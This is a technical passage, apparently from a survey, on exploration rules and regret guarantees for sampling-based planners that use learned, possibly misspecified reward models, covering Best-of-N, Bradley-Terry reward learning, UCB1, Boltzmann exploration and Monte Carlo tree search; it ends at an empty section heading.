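# Exploration strategies for sampling-based planning under learned, misspecified reward models

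## Searching over candidate plans with a learned reward

Sampling-based planning is a way of choosing a course of action when there are too many possible courses to examine them all. A sampling-based planner draws candidate plans at random, scores them, and uses the scores to decide which plans to examine further and which one to carry out. A candidate plan is a complete course of action, such as a sequence of commands to a robot arm or a written solution to a mathematics problem. Its true reward is the quantity that the planner's users want to make large. The planner usually cannot measure that quantity while it searches, so it relies on a reward model, a function learned from data that predicts the true reward of a plan. (Roboticists also use "sampling-based planning" for path planners such as the rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, which grows a tree of motions towards unexplored parts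 of a space. The term here means search over candidate plans in general.)

A courier can deliver twenty parcels to different addresses in more than two billion billion orders, so routing software cannot check every one. It shuffles the addresses into a few hundred orders, predicts from records of past rounds how long each would take, tries small changes to the most promising ones, and recommends one route. This planning loop proposes candidates, scores them, chooses what to examine next, and recommends a plan. The base distribution, here a random shuffle, supplies candidates before any scoring. The true reward is the time the courier actually saves on the road, and the reward model is the software's prediction of it.

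A planner chooses which plans to try separately from which plan to recommend. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) describes a planner by two strategies. One picks the option to try in each round, and the other picks the option to use if the search stopped after that round. A planner may sensibly spend many trials on plans that it would never recommend.

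Language models run the same loop on text. In the simplest version, Best-of-N, the language model draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this procedure with the language model as the base distribution. The true reward could be whether a proof passes a checker, or how helpful a person finds a reply. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls sampling, evaluating and selecting a standard framework for steering a language model without retraining it.

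Best-of-N scores every draw exactly once, so it makes no real choice about what to examine next. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners that do make this choice. They build a solution step by step and decide after each step which unfinished solution should get more computing time, often using Monte Carlo tree search. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, extends each by one token (a word or piece of a word), and drops those to which the language model itself assigns low probability. The reward model is used only at the end, to pick among the finished answers.

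An exploration rule determines which option the planner examines next, and three rules are common in the literature. The epsilon-greedy rule picks the option with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. The Boltzmann rule picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value divided by a temperature, so a higher temperature makes the choices more even. The upper-confidence rule picks the option with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus that is larger for options tried less often.

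### Learning a reward model

Developers train reward models mostly on human judgements, and those come in two forms. Annotators can rate each plan on a scale, in which case the model learns to predict the rating, typically by minimising the squared error. Or annotators see two plans and say which is better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every plan $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

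$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A one-point lead means that annotators prefer the plan 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))$. This formula uses only the differences between scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding a constant to all the scores therefore changes nothing, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

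For text, the reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Where answers are either right or wrong, developers can train the reward model on those labels instead. They can also label individual steps of a solution to train a process verifier, a model that scores partial plans.

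The form of the judgements made only a small difference in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which collected both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses and trained reward models on each. The paper tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, and a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons reached 91.5%. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the Bradley-Terry model to 92.7%, and the best combination of the two approaches reached 94.1%.

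The raw judgements were far less consistent than these figures suggest. Agreement between annotators on the comparisons was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.878 only after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying votes, contested pairs and pairs with no clear winner. The test is also easier than planning, because it only involves ordering two existing responses. A planner picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of plans, so one bad overestimate can decide which plan it chooses.

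Real preferences may not follow from hidden scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in that case, training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair of plans by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Because of the weighting, the same preferences can produce different scores depending on which pairs are compared most often. Suppose annotators prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time with probability two thirds. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best fit gives the three plans the same score. If A is compared with B very often and the other two pairs are equally rare, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, with A nearly 0.7 points ahead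 of B.

### Three sources of error

A reward model can be wrong because it had too little data, because the planner uses it to score plans unlike those in the training data, or because no setting of its parameters matches the true reward. The courier's software may have records of only ten rounds, or records only from the valley when today's addresses are in the hills. Or it may add up one fixed time per street, in which case it cannot represent rush hour, however many rounds are recorded.

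Only this last kind is misspecification in the strict sense used in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025). The true function lies outside the model class, so more data does not remove the misspecification.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, put all three into one bound. Let the class $\mathcal F$ contain finitely many functions, and fit one of them to $n$ examples by least squares. Write $\varepsilon_\infty$ for the largest gap, over all inputs, between the true function and a good approximation to it in the class. Write $C_\infty$ for the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in use and how often it occurred in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error in use is at most a constant times

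$$C_\infty\,\varepsilon_\infty^2 \;+\; C_\infty\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The second term comes from having too little data, and it vanishes as $n$ grows. The first term is zero if the class contains the true function, and a shift in inputs then only raises the number of examples needed. Otherwise, the first term remains however large $n$ gets, and the shift multiplies it.

Amortila and colleagues show that this multiplication is not just an artefact of the proof. When outputs lie between −1 and 1, the class contains a function that is never off by more than 0.05, and inputs are up to 100 times as frequent in use as in training, least squares can select a function whose typical error in use is almost 0.5, even with unlimited data. That function is exactly right on most of the training inputs and makes all its mistakes on inputs that were rare in training, so it fits the training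 data as well as the better function does. The fitting method is partly responsible, because the same paper gives another method, which compares functions only where their predictions clearly disagree, and whose error in the limit does not grow with $C_\infty$.

Planning itself creates such a shift, because the highest-scoring of a thousand sampled plans is unusual even when all of them come from the base distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the corresponding problem in training, where a language model learns to produce high-scoring responses and so drifts away from those used to train the reward model. The paper assumes that, in general, the reward model cannot represent the true human reward exactly. The parameters that fit the early responses best then stop being the best for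 later ones, and training may miss the optimum even with unlimited data. If the model could represent the true reward, the same function would be the best fit for both sets of responses.

Much of the literature uses "misspecification" more loosely. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) applies it to any stand-in reward that differs from the true one. In one example, a traffic controller's true reward combines commute time and acceleration, but the stand-in gives them the wrong relative weights. This is not misspecification in the strict sense, because the correctly weighted sum belongs to the same class and enough data on the true reward would find it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes misspecification from failures to generalise, and its central case fits the strict sense because a single reward function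 cannot represent a diverse society.

Theorems about search tend not to distinguish between causes of reward-model error. Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model $\hat r$ against the true reward $r^*$ by the average of $(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2$ over plans from the base distribution, so their results apply even when the model is strictly misspecified. However, we cannot tell from this average whether more data would help. It also gives little weight to large errors on plans that are rare under the base distribution.

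### Cumulative and simple regret

Regret measures how much reward a planner loses compared with the best choice. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean true reward of option $i$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best option. If the planner tries option $I_t$ in round $t$ and recommends option $J_n$ after $n$ rounds, its cumulative regret $R_n$ and simple regret $r_n$ are

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\big), \qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}.$$

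Cumulative regret counts the loss from every trial, while simple regret counts only the loss from the final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the subjects are ill patients and each wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A maker of skin cream tests several formulas before selling one, so simple regret fits because it measures the quality of the formula sold.

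Cumulative regret and simple regret can rank planners in opposite order. Suppose three routes have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. A planner that tries each route 30 times and then recommends the first has a cumulative regret of 24 and a simple regret of zero. A planner that always chooses the second route has a cumulative regret of 9 after 90 trials, but its simple regret stays at 0.1.

When a planner works in a simulator or on drafts of text, bad trials waste only computing time. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for using simple regret, and calls a planner consistent if its expected simple regret falls to zero as the search continues. Work on language models uses closely related measures. One, used by He and colleagues, is the expected true reward of the best possible answer minus that of the returned answer.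 Huang and colleagues and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead compare with another way of answering that earns a high true reward but need not be the best.

All these definitions use the true reward. A planner that receives only a reward model's scores can at most make the same expressions small with the scores in place of $\mu$, and its true regret may still be large.

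### A fixed model or true feedback

In fixed-model search, an unchanging reward model produces every score, and the search receives no true reward while it runs. This is usually the case when a language model answers a question. Wei and colleagues contrast it with reinforcement learning, where rewards permanently change the model's parameters instead of only guiding the search on the current problem.

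A fixed reward model that always gives the same plan the same score needs to score each plan only once, but the planner has not yet drawn most plans, and the value of an unfinished plan depends on completions that have not been scored. Exploration reduces this uncertainty about the model's scores. Even scoring every plan would reveal $\hat r$ completely but give no new information about $r^*$. The regret bound of He and colleagues reflects this distinction. One part covers the risk that the search discards the best answer along the way, and it approaches zero with more sampling at each step. Another part comes from the reward model's error, which sampling does not remove.

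In search with true feedback, the planner carries out a plan, receives its true reward with some noise, and refits its model before choosing again. The courier drives a different route each morning, and the software updates its predictions each evening. Exploration now also determines which data the model learns from.

Where the data are collected affects only how quickly a well-specified model learns, but it can change what a misspecified model learns. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a true curve of $x^2$ and a model limited to straight lines of the form $\beta x$. Given unlimited data spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares yields a slope of 0.75. Data from only the lower half of that range yield a slope of 0.375, so the model predicts 0.375 at $x=1$, where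 the true value is 1. A model of the form $\beta x^2$ would find the right curve from either set.

A learner may not notice that its model is misspecified. In the linear models that Sloman and colleagues examine, the most informative next input depends only on previous inputs, not on their outcomes, so surprising results never redirect the search. In their simulations, fitting a linear model to a quadratic curve produced a lasting bias, which was smaller when the model assumed noisier observations. These learners choose data to estimate parameters, whereas a planner also favours plans with high predicted reward, so the results apply only broadly to planning.

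Tang and colleagues describe the general mechanism: a learner that selects its own data uses its model twice, once to fit the data and once to choose them. They split the squared error of the fitted function $\hat f$ against the truth $f^*$, with $\bar f$ as the best function in the class and averages taken over the inputs that matter in the end:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

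The first term is the misspecification, and no choice of data affects it. The other two depend on which data the learner collected. The last can have either sign, so it can happen to offset part of the misspecification or add to it.

Some systems combine the two settings by keeping the reward model fixed during each search and changing it between searches. Wei and colleagues describe developers who use the solutions found by search to train the next reward model. Whether this counts as true feedback depends on where the labels come from. Labels from a proof checker or a person add new information about the true reward, while labels from the old reward model pass its errors on to the new one.

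## Exploration guarantees for a fixed set of plans when the reward is right

The standard guarantees for exploration rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses which arm of a slot machine to pull. Each arm gives a random reward around its own unknown mean, and the player must learn from these rewards which arm is best. In planning, each of $K$ candidate plans is an arm, and trying a plan reveals its true reward plus noise. This is the simplest kind of search with true feedback, because the planner can try every plan many times and keep a separate average for each one instead of fitting a model to all of them.

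Let $\Delta_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ be the gap between plan $i$ and the best plan, and let $T_i(n)$ be the number of times the planner has tried plan $i$ after $n$ trials. The expected cumulative regret is then

$$\mathbb E[R_n]=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb E[T_i(n)],$$

so bounding it comes down to counting how often a rule tries inferior plans.

Suppose a game-playing planner compares two plans in an accurate simulator. One plan wins 60% of its games and the other 50%, so the gap is 0.1. Over a million games, always choosing the worse plan would give, on average, 100,000 fewer wins than always choosing the better one, and alternating between the two would give 50,000 fewer.

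### The Lai-Robbins lower bound

A good rule has to keep trying plans that look inferior, because any of them may only have had bad luck. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, calculated how often. Their bound covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $n$ on every problem of a given kind. (This excludes a rule that always picks the first plan, which has no regret when that plan happens to be the best.) For every such rule,

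$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb E[R_n]}{\ln n}\;\ge\;\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\Delta_i}{D_i}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the rewards of plan $i$ and those of the best plan. It measures how much evidence an average trial of plan $i$ gives that the plan is not as good as the best one. When the rewards are wins and losses,

$$D_i=\mu_i\ln\frac{\mu_i}{\mu^*}+(1-\mu_i)\ln\frac{1-\mu_i}{1-\mu^*}.$$

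Regret must grow at least logarithmically with $n$, and in the long run the planner must try each inferior plan at least about $\ln n/D_i$ times. In the example, $D_i$ is 0.0204 and $\ln n$ is 13.8, which gives 677 trials of the worse plan and a regret of about 68. The theorem applies in the limit of large $n$, so 68 is a benchmark for a million games, not a strict minimum.

The proof compares the actual problem with an altered one in which the inferior plan is slightly better than all the others. If the rule tries this plan fewer than $\ln n/D_i$ times, the record of results is at most about $n$ times as probable in the actual problem as in the altered one. But in the altered problem a good rule should use the plan almost always, and the probability that it tries the plan so few times is even smaller than about $1/n$. So few trials must therefore be rare in the actual problem too.

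Lai and Robbins also constructed the first upper-confidence rules that attain the bound. Such a rule cycles through the plans and keeps track of a leader, the plan with the highest average among those it has tried often enough. It tries the plan whose turn it is if that plan's mean could plausibly be as high as the leader's average, and otherwise tries the leader. These rules are generally hard to compute, and their guarantee holds only in the limit. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) gave simpler rules with bounds that hold for any number of trials.

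### Epsilon-greedy exploration

If the epsilon-greedy rule uses a constant $\varepsilon$, each trial is a random pick of plan $i$ with probability $\varepsilon/K$, however much the planner has already learned. The regret is therefore at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, n}{K}\sum_i\Delta_i,$$

which grows linearly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the planner in the example plays about 100,000 games with a random plan. Half of them go to the worse plan, at a cost of 5,000 wins, and any mistakes in the other games come on top.

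The remedy is to explore less as the averages become more reliable. Auer and colleagues use the schedule

$$\varepsilon_n=\min\Big\{1,\frac{cK}{d^2 n}\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a constant above 5 and $d$ is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap. They prove that trial $n$ goes to a given inferior plan with probability at most $c/(d^2n)$ plus terms that vanish faster. Because $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ grows like $\ln n$, the regret is logarithmic.

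The main term, $c/(d^2n)$, is the chance of picking the plan at random. The rest is the chance that the plan wrongly has the highest average, which can happen only if its average or the best plan's average is off by at least half the gap. The random picks alone very probably give every plan at least about $(c/d^2)\ln n$ trials. With that many trials, the chance of an error that large falls faster than $1/n$.

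In the example, $c=6$ and $d=0.1$ make the first 1,200 games completely random and lower $\varepsilon$ to 0.0012 by the millionth. The random picks lose about 460 wins, compared with 5,000 at the constant rate. However, this choice of $d$ requires knowing that the gap is at least 0.1. With $d=0.3$, the planner explores only a ninth as much after the start, and the same argument only shows that the chance of a mistake falls like $n^{-1/3}$. Summing over all trials gives a bound that grows like $n^{2/3}$.

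Exploring more than necessary is safe but adds regret. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) derives lower bounds on regret by counting the random picks. If $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/t$, the regret after $T$ trials is at least of order $\ln T$. If $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/t^{1-\alpha}$, the regret is at least of order $T^\alpha$, so a rate of $1/\sqrt t$ gives regret of at least order $\sqrt T$.

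Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven problems with two or ten plans, over 100,000 trials each. They set $d$ to the true gap and searched for the best $c$ on each problem. With these settings, the schedule almost always had the lowest regret. But no single $c$ worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and results usually deteriorated quickly as $c$ moved away from its best value. The schedule also did less well on two of the ten-plan problems, because it spends as many random trials on a clearly worse plan as on a nearly optimal one.

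### UCB1

UCB1, the best-known upper-confidence rule, does not need to know the gap. Its bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean. If $\bar X_s$ is the average of $s$ rewards between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, then

$$P\big(\bar X_s\ge\mu+a\big)\le e^{-2sa^2},$$

and the same limit applies to an average that is too low by $a$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $t^{-4}$ and solving for $a$ gives $a=\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$. UCB1 tries every plan once and from then on picks the plan with the highest value of

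$$\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_i}},$$

where $t$ is the number of trials so far and $T_i$ is the number that went to plan $i$. The bonus shrinks as the planner tries the plan and grows slowly while it does not, so every plan eventually gets another chance.

Suppose UCB1 picks an inferior plan $i$. Then the best plan's average must be too low by at least its bonus, or plan $i$'s average must be too high by at least its bonus, or the bonus of plan $i$ must still exceed half the gap. After $8\ln n/\Delta_i^2$ trials of plan $i$, its bonus is too small for that. For any given numbers of trials of the two plans, each of the other two events has a probability of at most $t^{-4}$. There are at most $t^2$ combinations of such numbers, which leaves a total of at most $2t^{-2}$ at trial $t$. Summed over all $t$, this is $\pi^2/3$, so plan $i$ gets at most $8\ln n/\Delta_i^2+1+\pi^2/3$ trials on average,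 and

$$\mathbb E[R_n]\le 8\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

In the example, the main term is $8\times13.8/0.1$, or about 1,105, and the second term adds 0.4. UCB1 therefore loses at most about 1,105 wins on average in a million games, while a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 loses at least 5,000. The constant rate's minimum loss exceeds UCB1's maximum only after about 195,000 games, so for shorter searches the bounds do not show which rule is better. Below about 7,000 games, UCB1's bound is uninformative because it exceeds the loss from choosing the worse plan every time.

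UCB1's bound is also about 16 times the Lai-Robbins benchmark of 68. A variant called UCB2 tries the chosen plan in blocks of growing length. This can bring the main term of the bound as close as desired to $\ln n/(2\Delta_i)$ per plan, or 69 in the example, but the constant term then becomes very large. In their experiments, Auer and colleagues did better with a bonus based on each plan's observed variance. This bonus usually performed about as well as a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule, but they could not prove a bound for it.

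The bound divides by the gap, so it becomes very large when two plans are nearly equal, but each mistake then loses little, and the regret cannot exceed $\Delta n$. For two plans and a million trials, the worst gap is about 0.01, where UCB1's regret is at most about 10,500. Over all possible gaps, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{Kn\ln n}$. *Maillard Sampling* (Bian and Jun, 2021) compares this with the best achievable worst case, which is of order $\sqrt{Kn}$. UCB1 assumes no relation between the rewards of different plans, so it keeps its guarantee where rules that assume a linear reward model fail, as *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) points out. But its regret grows with the number of plans, and it has to try each of them at least once.

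### Boltzmann exploration and its repair

Let $\eta_t$ be the inverse of the Boltzmann rule's temperature at trial $t$, so plan $i$ has weight $e^{\eta_t\bar X_i}$. A constant temperature fails for the same reason as a constant $\varepsilon$. At a temperature of 0.1, the planner in the example would choose the worse plan 27% of the time even if it knew both means exactly, and so lose about 26,900 wins.

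*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that when all plans share one temperature schedule, lowering the temperature fast enough for some problems is too fast for others. Even if the mean rewards are known exactly, the inverse temperature $\eta_t$ has to grow at least as fast as $\ln(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$ to keep the regret of order $\ln T/\Delta$. For a gap of $\Delta = 0.1$, that rate is roughly $10\ln t$. But the paper also constructs a problem on which any schedule that keeps $\eta_t$ above $2\ln t$ from the start has linear regret.

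In that problem, one plan always gives a reward of 0.5, and a better one gives 1 with probability 0.5 plus the gap, and otherwise 0. Suppose the gap is 0.1, $\eta_t=4\ln t$, and the planner starts by trying each plan once. With probability 0.4, the better plan returns 0 on that first trial, so its average is zero. Under the rule, the planner then tries it again at trial $t$ with probability $1/(1+t^2)$. These probabilities add up to less than 0.4 over all later trials, so the planner has more than a 60% chance of never returning to the better plan. The overall chance of this outcome is at least 24%, and the expected loss over a million trials is at least about 24,000. Cooling more slowly avoids this outcome but spends more trials on the worse plan. With $\eta_t=2\ln t$, exact averages and the same gap, the planner still has a 6% chance of picking the worse plan at the millionth trial.

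One possible remedy is to keep the temperature high for a first phase and then lower it abruptly. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for this schedule, but the planner must know the gap and the total number of trials. In the example, the first phase would last about 120,000 games.

Their better solution starts from an equivalent description of the Boltzmann rule. Add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each $\eta_t\bar X_i$ and pick the highest sum. Relative to the averages, the noise then has the same size, $1/\eta_t$, for every plan, whether its average rests on one trial or on thousands. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace this common size with $C/\sqrt{T_i}$, so that each plan's noise shrinks with its own number of trials. A plan that failed on its only trial keeps its full noise and soon gets another chance. If the rewards have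 noise level $\sigma$ and $C=\sigma$, the regret is of order

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\sigma^2\ln^2(T\Delta_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\Delta_i}.$$

This requires neither the gap nor the number of trials, but the logarithm is squared, so the rule falls short of the Lai-Robbins rate.

Maillard sampling, which Bian and Jun took from a 2013 thesis and analysed more sharply, removes that shortcoming. It picks plan $i$ with probability proportional to

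$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T_i\,\hat\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the difference between the highest average and that of plan $i$. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can be set to 0.5. A plan that trails by 0.1 after one trial then has 98% of the leader's weight, and after 100 trials it has 14%. The main term of the regret bound can be brought down to $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_i$ per plan, which is 69 in the example.

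A single temperature schedule can still work when there are many good plans. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies $m$ plans whose means are drawn at random from a distribution in which the chance of a mean within $\epsilon$ of 1 is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. If the means are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, about 10 of 1,000 plans have a mean above 0.99. When the rule doesn't pick the plan with the highest observed average, it usually picks another very good one. Its regret, averaged over such problems, is at most of order $m+T/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is lowest with about $\sqrt T$ plans, where it is of order $\sqrt T$, the near-optimal rate in this setting.

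Whether this condition is plausible depends on the planner's base distribution. Overman and Bayati compare the condition to a language model having a reasonable chance of producing a correct answer, but this is only an analogy, and they prove no result for language models. In their simulations, trying every plan once at the start hurt performance when there were many plans. Variants that skipped this step and started from a prior estimate for each plan did better than UCB and the other baselines, even when the estimates were noisy.

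### Simple regret

All of the upper bounds so far are for cumulative regret. For simple regret, wasteful exploration can be a good strategy. Uniform sampling tries all plans equally often and recommends the one with the highest average. Bubeck and colleagues prove that its expected simple regret is at most

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\Delta_i\,e^{-\Delta_i^2\lfloor n/K\rfloor},$$

because the planner errs only if an inferior plan's average reaches that of the best plan, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of that. After 1,000 games in the example, the expected simple regret is below 0.0007, although uniform sampling has by then lost 50 wins along the way.

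The corresponding bound for upper-confidence sampling falls only polynomially. With a bonus of $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/T_i}$, where $\alpha>1$, and the most-tried plan as the recommendation, it is

$$\frac{K}{\alpha-1}\Big(\frac nK-1\Big)^{-2(\alpha-1)}$$

once $n$ is large enough. UCB1's own bonus has $\alpha=2$, so doubling the number of trials cuts the bound to about a quarter.

A sharper proof could not make this rate exponential. Bubeck and colleagues show that with three or more plans whose rewards are 0 or 1, the simple regret of upper-confidence sampling cannot fall faster than some power of $n$ for at least one ordering of the plans, whatever the recommendation rule. A rule with logarithmic cumulative regret tries a bad-looking plan only about $\ln n$ times. The best plan can fail in all of those trials, with a probability that is itself a power of $n$, and the planner then cannot identify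 it. More generally, the smaller a rule's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound they prove on its simple regret.

Uniform sampling eventually achieves lower regret than upper-confidence sampling, but usually only in searches so long that both regrets are too small to matter. It gives each of the $K$ plans just $n/K$ of the $n$ trials, whereas upper-confidence sampling soon concentrates on the few best. In simulations with 20 plans, Bubeck and colleagues found that upper-confidence sampling had lower regret at moderate values of $n$.

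Other rules aim directly at simple regret. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, show that epsilon-greedy sampling with a constant rate makes simple regret fall exponentially, although its cumulative regret is linear. When there are many plans, trying the current best plan half the time roughly doubles the exponent compared with their bound for uniform sampling. They also replace the logarithm in the upper-confidence bonus with a square root, which makes the rule explore more and gives a bound that falls like $e^{-c\sqrt n/2}$, where $c$ sets the size of the bonus. On random problems with 32 plans, averaged over 10,000 runs, at least one of these two rules had lower simple regret than standard upper-confidence sampling at every number of trials tested. Painter and colleagues prove that simple regret also falls exponentially for a tree version of the Boltzmann rule.

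Successive Rejects, a rule covered in the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), works in $K-1$ phases and drops the plan with the lowest average reward after each. Its simple regret is of order $e^{-cn/(H\ln K)}$, where $c$ is a constant and $H$ is the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the inferior plans. With 20 plans, one of them 0.1 worse than the best and 18 of them 0.5 worse, $H$ is 172, whereas the corresponding quantity for uniform sampling, $K/\Delta^2$ where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, is 2,000.

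Exponential rates hold for a fixed set of gaps. Over all possible gaps, Bubeck and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee an expected simple regret below $\tfrac1{20}\sqrt{K/n}$, and uniform sampling comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate. Proofs often bound simple regret by the probability of not recommending the best plan, which *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes as always available. This bound is crude when many plans are nearly as good as the best, because it treats recommending any of them as a complete failure.

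### What the proofs assume

All the results above concern a fixed, finite set of plans whose true mean rewards do not change during the search. They differ in their other assumptions about the rewards and in what the planner must know beforehand.

| Result | Rewards | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Lai-Robbins lower bound | Known type of distribution, one unknown parameter per plan | The rule must do well on every problem of that type |
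| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ falling like $1/n$ | Between 0 and 1 | A positive lower bound on the smallest gap |
| UCB1 | Between 0 and 1 | None |
| Boltzmann rule with a high, then falling temperature | Between 0 and 1 | The gap and the number of trials |
| Boltzmann rule with separate noise for each plan | Noise with thin tails | The noise level, at least roughly |
| Maillard sampling | Noise with thin tails | The noise level |
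| One falling temperature with many plans | 0 or 1 | Many nearly perfect plans |
| Uniform sampling (simple regret) | Between 0 and 1 | None |

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues extend their repaired Boltzmann rule to rewards with occasional extreme values by replacing the plain average with a more robust one. Auer and colleagues note that their bounds for UCB1 and epsilon-greedy do not need independent rewards. Two plans may share the same dice rolls in the simulator, for example. For each plan, it is enough that the expected value of the next reward, given that plan's earlier rewards, equals its true mean:

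$$\mathbb E\big[X_{i,t}\mid X_{i,1},\dots,X_{i,t-1}\big]=\mu_i.$$

Every upper bound above assumes that the samples are unbiased. Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that an average settles near the expected value of the samples. Suppose that a learned evaluator scores the simulated games and gives the 50% plan an average of 0.7. The proof for UCB1 assigns a probability of at most $t^{-4}$ to an average that exceeds the true mean by more than the bonus. But once the planner has tried this plan well over 700 times in the million games, the bonus is clearly below 0.2, and the average normally exceeds the true mean by more than the bonus. More trials make this more certain, because the average settles ever closer to 0.7.

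## Exploration guarantees in tree search when the reward is right

UCB1 has to try every plan at least once, which is impractical when a plan is a long series of decisions. Two options at each of 40 steps make more than a trillion plans. But many of these plans share their first steps, so trying one also gives evidence about others that begin the same way. Tree search uses this overlap. Each node is a situation, each branch is an action, and a plan is a path from the root (the present situation) to a leaf. As in the bandit problem, each trial reveals the true reward of the plan tried, possibly with noise.

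### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds only part of the tree, one trial at a time. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divide a trial into four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner uses an exploration rule to choose an action, moves to the next node and repeats this until it leaves the part of the tree built so far.
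2. Expansion: it adds the new situation to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new node, either by playing on to the end with a simple rule or with a neural network trained to predict the result.
4. Backing up: it goes back along the path to the root and updates the visit count and average reward of every node on the way.

When time runs out, the planner typically takes the root action with the highest average return, then searches again from the new situation. Proofs often cover a simpler version of the algorithm in which every trial runs to the same fixed depth.

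Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the best-known version, UCT (short for "UCB applied to trees"). It treats every node as a separate bandit problem whose arms are the actions available there. If the planner has visited a node $t$ times and taken action $a$ there $s_a$ times, with average reward $\bar X_a$, it picks the action with the highest value of

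$$\bar X_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{s_a}}.$$

With $c=\sqrt2$ this is UCB1.

"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" tested UCT on random game trees. With $B$ moves per turn and $D$ turns, a tree has $B^D$ leaves, but the number of trials UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly like $B^{D/2}$. Alpha-beta search, the classical method for such games, scaled similarly. However, the paper's theorem does not cover these tests, because they used an exploration bonus that changed with depth.

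### Why node averages drift

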